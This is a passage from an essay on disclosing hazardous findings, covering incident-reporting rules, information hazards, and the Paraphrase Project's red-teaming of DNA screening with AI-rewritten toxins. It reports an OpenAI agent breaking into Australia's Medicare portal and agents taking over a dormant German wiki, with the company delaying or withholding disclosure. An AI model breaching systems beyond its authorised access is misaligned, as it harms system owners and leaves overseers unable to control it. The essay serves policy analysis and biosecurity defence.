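OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about the delay and about the email, which OpenAI had sent to a public mailbox for security tips. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

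A finder who had only noticed the flaw would have been right to use that mailbox. OpenAI's message offered technical evidence and a briefing, much as a good vulnerability report does, and the agency treated it as one, checking the claim and rating the impact as low. But OpenAI was also responsible for the intruder. The government needed to know that a foreign company's agent had entered one of its systems, and a process designed for reporting flaws was a poor way to tell it.

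The delay also meant that someone else's agent could have found the same way into the portal before it was fixed. For almost a month after 12 August, OpenAI knew how to get in, but the people running the portal did not know they had a problem. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to warn people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

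### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September, six days after that email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers cases in which a model acts against its instructions, its intended goals or its safety limits. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The Medicare breach would probably have counted as a complex case.

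OpenAI also decides what counts as a security incident. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI later said it was not a security incident.

After Australian officials read about the new deadlines, the security chief at Services Australia said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". That condition could have protected the investigation while staff looked for other damage, but without an end date, it would also have let either side keep the breach from the public indefinitely.

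### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require some AI developers to report incidents.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
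| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

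If a 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. With a 15-day limit, it would have heard two weeks earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI's team recorded the breach, or the nine days before the news got from a mailbox to the prime minister's office. A company can also delay the start of the time limit by saying that it is still establishing what happened, as OpenAI said here.

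None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 mainly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe, along with some in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches comes closer, but that report would have gone to Brussels. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, from the Czech public broadcaster, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that disclosing such incidents was currently up to them. Both said they would welcome a duty to report.

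Australia may make AI safety reporting mandatory. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But the recommendation only asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. The recommendation sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce a law in 2027, with a regulator that can impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

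The existing laws do less about capabilities that have not yet caused an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state of California a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company that discovered a dangerous capability the day after sending one summary could wait until the next to report it. The EU code requires a report on a model's risks by the time the model is released in Europe, which may be weeks after the developer started using it internally.

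### What governments might do with a warning

Kolt and colleagues warn that the intended recipients of a report may misuse it. Governments have faced this temptation with software flaws for years, because a flaw that endangers their own citizens also gives their spies a way into foreign computers.

The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws it finds. When an agency finds an unknown flaw, a board drawn from several departments weighs the benefit of telling the vendor against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or law enforcement. Rules published in 2017 favour disclosure in most cases, but the board meets in secret, and the NSA runs its secretariat. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year but did not say how many it kept secret.

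The risk of keeping software flaws secret became clear in 2017. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Windows for about five years when somebody stole its exploit and published it. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organisations had not installed it, and a worm called WannaCry spread using the exploit and disrupted hospitals across Britain.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them, often before a patch exists. The rule also restricts researchers from sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. That December, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business, whose engineer had reported the main Log4j flaw to its maintainers without promptly telling the government. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had helped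 Chinese state hackers obtain more unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with this, but outsiders cannot trace a particular attack to a compulsory report.

Capability reporting would resemble China's rule in one uncomfortable way, since companies would have to tell the state about a danger before anyone had dealt with it. But a capability report can be much less useful to an attacker than a vulnerability report. If a developer tells an agency that its model broke into eight of ten test networks, the agency learns how serious the danger is but doesn't get the model. If the report also listed unpatched flaws the model had found, the agency's hackers could use them the same day, so the developer should send those flaws to the vendors and leave them out of the report.

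O'Brien and colleagues similarly want the coordinator to collect only what it needs to sort reports, and Kolt and colleagues would let developers send the most sensitive details to only some agencies. But the IAPS scheme also asks an agency to repeat the developer's evaluation, which requires access to the model. Congress would have to decide which agencies could run the model and forbid them to use that access for their own operations.

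## What should researchers do with a hazardous finding that no one can patch?

Coordinated disclosure ends in publication because a fix makes publication reasonably safe, but some findings have no fix. A team that learns how to make a biological virus more contagious may have no vendor to tell and no patch to wait for, and the details could be as dangerous in ten years as they are today.

A disclosure deadline is useless as a threat when nobody can produce a fix. But if researchers keep the finding secret permanently, other scientists cannot check it or build defences against it.

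### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, once people knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, other countries had more reason to think they could build one.

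An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something that is already public. Attackers could do harm in many ways and have to work out which are worth trying. Experts who announce what worries them most make that easier.

A 90-day deadline doesn't suit any of these hazards by default. A pathogen's sequence is just as dangerous after 90 days, but researchers can usually leave it out of a paper for as long as the danger lasts. An idea is harder to withhold partially, because explaining why a result matters may give the idea away. With an attention hazard, even announcing a date for releasing the details can do the damage. Project Zero can name a product with an unfixed flaw because everyone expects software to have flaws, but a biologist who announced a sealed finding about a named virus would tell attackers much more.

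Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an attacker who notices them may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

Instead of a disclosure deadline, researchers could set a date to review whether the finding should stay secret, without committing to publish it then. This wouldn't pressure anyone to produce a fix, but it would prevent the finding from staying secret only because everyone had forgotten about it.

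### A drug-discovery model turned towards poisons

In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, to speak at a conference on new technology and weapons control. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, the invitation often prompts speakers to think about how others could misuse their work. The company's staff used an AI model that designs medicines and normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, they changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead.

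*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that the model produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules the model predicted would be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of them. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two arms-control specialists published a short warning. Its summary of what happened, which Ekins reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, was that "a thought experiment evolved into a computational proof." The warning left out the operational details.

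In Bostrom's terms, Urbina and colleagues published the idea but withheld the data, which was the list of molecules. Someone who already worked with such models could probably repeat the experiment from a one-sentence description, so withholding the list protected mainly against people who could have used it but not produced their own. The press coverage that followed added an attention hazard by drawing more notice to the idea.

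The danger may have been small anyway. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. When the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, it used sarin, a nerve agent known since the 1930s. A group like that needs the skill to make and spread a poison much more than it needs a new poison. However, a new molecule might not appear on the lists that suppliers and customs officers check.

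The warning's benefit is also hard to judge. It alerted people who design drugs with AI to a risk that many of them had not considered, and it gave arms-control officials a concrete example. But no single company or agency could fix the problem. Publishing the idea was still defensible, since most people able to use it could have thought of it themselves, and without it the warning would have persuaded few readers.

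The team had earlier chosen to generate this list of molecules. Finders of software flaws don't face that choice, because a flaw in a router exists whether or not anyone looks for it. A much smaller run might have proved the same point. Researchers can sometimes avoid creating a hazard by testing a dangerous idea on a harmless substitute.

### The Paraphrase Project

Biologists who want to make a protein usually order the DNA that encodes it from a company. Many of these companies use screening software that compares each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used free AI tools to change the sequence of ricin, a plant toxin, while keeping its predicted shape much the same. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*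 compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

Two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test thousands of these variants, and their screening let them through. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, saw almost none of 10,000 variants caught, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). This was all done on computers, and nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous.

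A White House biosecurity official read an early write-up at the workshop and told Horvitz he probably should not distribute it. The team treated the problem as a zero-day vulnerability and took advice from Microsoft's security staff. The dates below come mostly from a Microsoft podcast with four of the people involved.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann discover the weakness |
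| One to two weeks later | The major screening tools have a first patch |
| About July 2024 | After wider tests, the team gives DNA companies worldwide the details and the patches |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preliminary paper that leaves out much of the data |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the full paper, with some material under restricted access |
| July 2026 | The team publishes a further test of the patched tools |

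The first patch dealt with ricin, but a tool that detects rewritten ricin might still miss other toxins. So the team tested variants of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 of them viral proteins. It used software to predict the shapes of about 70,000 variants and focused mainly on those that seemed most likely to work.

Before the patches, results varied by tool, and some tools flagged barely any of these likelier variants. Afterwards, the tools flagged 97% of the rewritten sequences and missed about 3%, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Those variants were made with the tools of 2023. Two years later, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience pointed out that design tools had advanced and said he would like the study repeated every six months.

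### What the patches did not cover

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four patched tools could still recognise rewritten toxins when a customer ordered only pieces of them. Two did this well, even with pieces only 50 DNA letters long. A US government framework had asked for screening at 200 letters. Of the other two tools, one missed many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, though different versions of both did better.

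Most of the people running this test had helped make the patches, and several worked for companies that sell or use the software. They also identified the tools only by number. This keeps attackers from learning which tool is weakest, but a DNA company choosing software cannot learn this from the paper either.

Wittmann and colleagues expect the present approach to fail if AI tools learn to design working toxins that barely resemble natural ones. Current tools seem largely unable to do this. Wittmann and another group of researchers tested the question in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Their results suggest that the AI tools they tested may not be able to change a protein enough to evade patched software while keeping the protein working. Screening software may eventually have to predict what a sequence does instead of comparing it with a list, but no such tool is ready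 for use yet.

Patched software also can't help if a company ignores its warnings or doesn't check its customers. In a study described in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 36 of 38 DNA companies shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus ordered by a made-up organisation with no laboratory. The virus was well known, so the problem was not that the companies failed to recognise AI-designed sequences.

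### Why this finding could follow CVD

The patches made a disguised version of ricin harder to order, although ricin itself remained just as poisonous. The team had found a weakness in software, which its makers could update. Those makers and the large DNA companies were also easy to reach, because more than 40 companies and related organisations belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which already shared advice on screening.

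Urbina and colleagues had no comparable group to tell. Many kinds of supplier sell chemicals and equipment, and no update to one shared program would have protected the public from a new nerve agent.

Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, noted that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. A researcher with a hazardous finding can therefore look for a checkpoint between the information and the harm, such as a DNA company or a supplier of rare equipment. If there is one, the researcher should tell its operators first. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help AI developers reach these operators before publishing, much as CERT/CC does for software.

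Defenders can keep records even where they may fail to recognise a dangerous design. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (Hunter, 2024) reports that the biologists David Baker and George Church proposed storing the DNA sequences of artificial proteins for use in screening. These records could also help investigators trace a DNA order after an attack.

Even in this favourable case, a standard deadline would have worked badly. Under a 90-day rule, the team would have published in January 2024, about six months before it gave the wider industry the patches. Wittmann said the team patched the weakness within two weeks and wrote a paper within a month, but then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to put in it.

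### Review before publication

Horvitz's team spent some of that time consulting government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought such information should never be released. The journal's reviewers had a different concern, since their usual job is to check that others can repeat the work. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for that.

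Reviewers faced this problem in 2011, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Officials struggled to find a workable way to send those details only to scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and changed its advice, and both journals then published the work in full. By the time a journal sees a paper, the dangerous work is done and several people have the results.

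The same difficulty is worse in AI research, because authors often put papers online before any conference has reviewed them. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations on this in 2021. It asked researchers to report more about their work's possible effects and to make discussing them normal. It asked research leaders to consider those effects earlier in a project and to praise staff who point out bad ones. It also asked conferences and journals to include possible effects in their review criteria and to send risky papers through a separate process.

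The advice to research leaders is the most useful for a hazardous finding because it applies while a team can still choose a safer experiment. If a colleague had asked Urbina's team beforehand how many molecules it needed to make its point, the answer might have been a few dozen. The advice to conferences comes too late for a paper that is already online. All six recommendations are voluntary, so they mainly restrain people who were already inclined to be careful.

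Reviewers also have their own interests. A company reviewing its employees' work may call a result hazardous because it is commercially valuable or embarrassing, and outside experts may be the author's competitors. Including people from several kinds of organisation reduces this problem but slows the review. A deadline would help, though it should apply to the reviewers' decision rather than to publication of the finding. Reviewers might have 30 days to approve a paper, ask for specific cuts or explain in writing why it should wait.

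### Holding part of it back

Authors can publish a finding without its most dangerous parts. Alexanian said the Paraphrase team asked whether making each item public would make an attack easier than it already is. The team published many details that it judged would not, and the 2025 paper contains a lot that the 2024 version left out.

Vague warnings are less persuasive. People who had read several papers about AI and biological weapons told Alexanian that they found this one much more convincing because it contained data. Without evidence, readers have to take the author's word, and a DNA company might reasonably decline to spend money on that basis.

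How well partial release works depends on who wants the withheld information. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* considers withholding some of the data used to train chemistry models, and distinguishes between ordinary people, committed small groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and states. A state may be able to rebuild the missing data, and an ordinary person could do little with it. Withholding therefore matters most for the small groups, which might be able to use a finished dataset but not produce one.

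The protection can disappear quickly if others have the missing material. The developers of Evo, an openly available AI model trained on DNA, removed harmful viral data from its training set. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users later put such data back by training the model further.

A developer can also release a finding or a model in stages and watch for misuse before going further, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. This gives defenders time to prepare, but if no defence is possible, each stage only postpones the decision about whether to release everything. Watching for misuse may not help either, because a group building a weapon would try to stay hidden until it used the weapon.

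### Managed access

Under *managed access*, authors publish the main result and share the sensitive parts only with vetted people. The Paraphrase team proposed this to *Science* after reviewers asked for details the team had withheld. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, this may be the first time a leading journal has formally accepted such an arrangement.

IBBIS runs the scheme, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to do so permanently. The team sorted the sensitive material into three tiers. The lowest contains the rewritten sequences, the next adds whether the software caught each one, and the highest contains the program that produced the sequences. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.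 Under the rules, IBBIS can release material once the risk has passed, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

This arrangement could favour insiders, because approval is easier for applicants from recognised institutions than for independent researchers or scientists whose universities are little known abroad. IBBIS tries to limit this by approving most applicants with a sound reason, accepting explanations from people without an affiliation, and telling rejected applicants why, so they can reply. These terms are better than those of the jailbreak bounties. But Alexanian is one of the paper's authors, and Microsoft, which led the research, paid for the scheme. A critic who suspects the patches work less well than the paper claims has to ask the authors' partner for the data.

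Managed access can slow down defenders, but less than silence would. A company building new screening software has to apply for access and wait. If the journals had followed the advisory board's first recommendation, in December 2011, a flu researcher might have had nowhere to apply. The DNA companies didn't need to wait for the paper, because the team had given them the patches more than a year earlier.

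Under a permanent scheme, the risk of a leak also grows as more people gain access. Suppose that IBBIS approved 50 people a year, and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever leaking the material. The risk of a leak would be about 5% after one year and 63% after 20 years, when 1,000 people would have had access. The growing risk matters less if the material loses its value as design tools and screening improve. For something that stays dangerous, such as the sequence of a lethal virus, the committee might have to approve far fewer people.

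The Paraphrase team accepted that no committee can stop an outsider from repeating the work with the same free tools. Beal said there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind" someone already in the room. The scheme is meant to keep a ready-made product from people who couldn't easily make their own.

### Asking others who hold the same finding

The unilateralist's curse is especially serious for a finding with no fix, because one publication can undo everyone else's restraint and no patch will follow. Suppose the ten people in the earlier example, each with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, agree to publish only if at least three are in favour. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful publication falls from 65% to 7%.

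Such a rule also prevents a single cautious member from vetoing publication. If publication would do good and each of the ten members had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, at least three would almost certainly support it. Requiring unanimous consent would block publication 65% of the time.

The other nine are hard to find. Urbina's team could have asked other companies with similar models whether they had tried the same thing, but asking would have given the idea away. Consulting widely also increases the number of people who might leak it. The Paraphrase team sensibly considered anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours worth including. Telling such people adds little risk, since they could soon discover the finding themselves, and their silence or agreement is the most informative. A coordinator such as IBBIS could put two teams in touch if both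 had already reported the same finding to it.

But people who work in the same field may share its blind spots, so their errors may not be independent. Ten drug designers could all underestimate a danger that an arms-control specialist would see at once. Urbina's team included two such specialists. A group of experts may also agree to keep a finding secret from members of the public who would bear the consequences of an attack.

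The agreement doesn't bind anyone who refuses to join it. If one of the ten insists on deciding alone, the risk cannot fall below that person's own 10%. The others can still decide in advance whom they would warn. If they learn that someone is about to publish, they should immediately tell hospitals, suppliers or governments what to look for, even if the advice is incomplete, because waiting would only keep these defenders from hearing it before publication.
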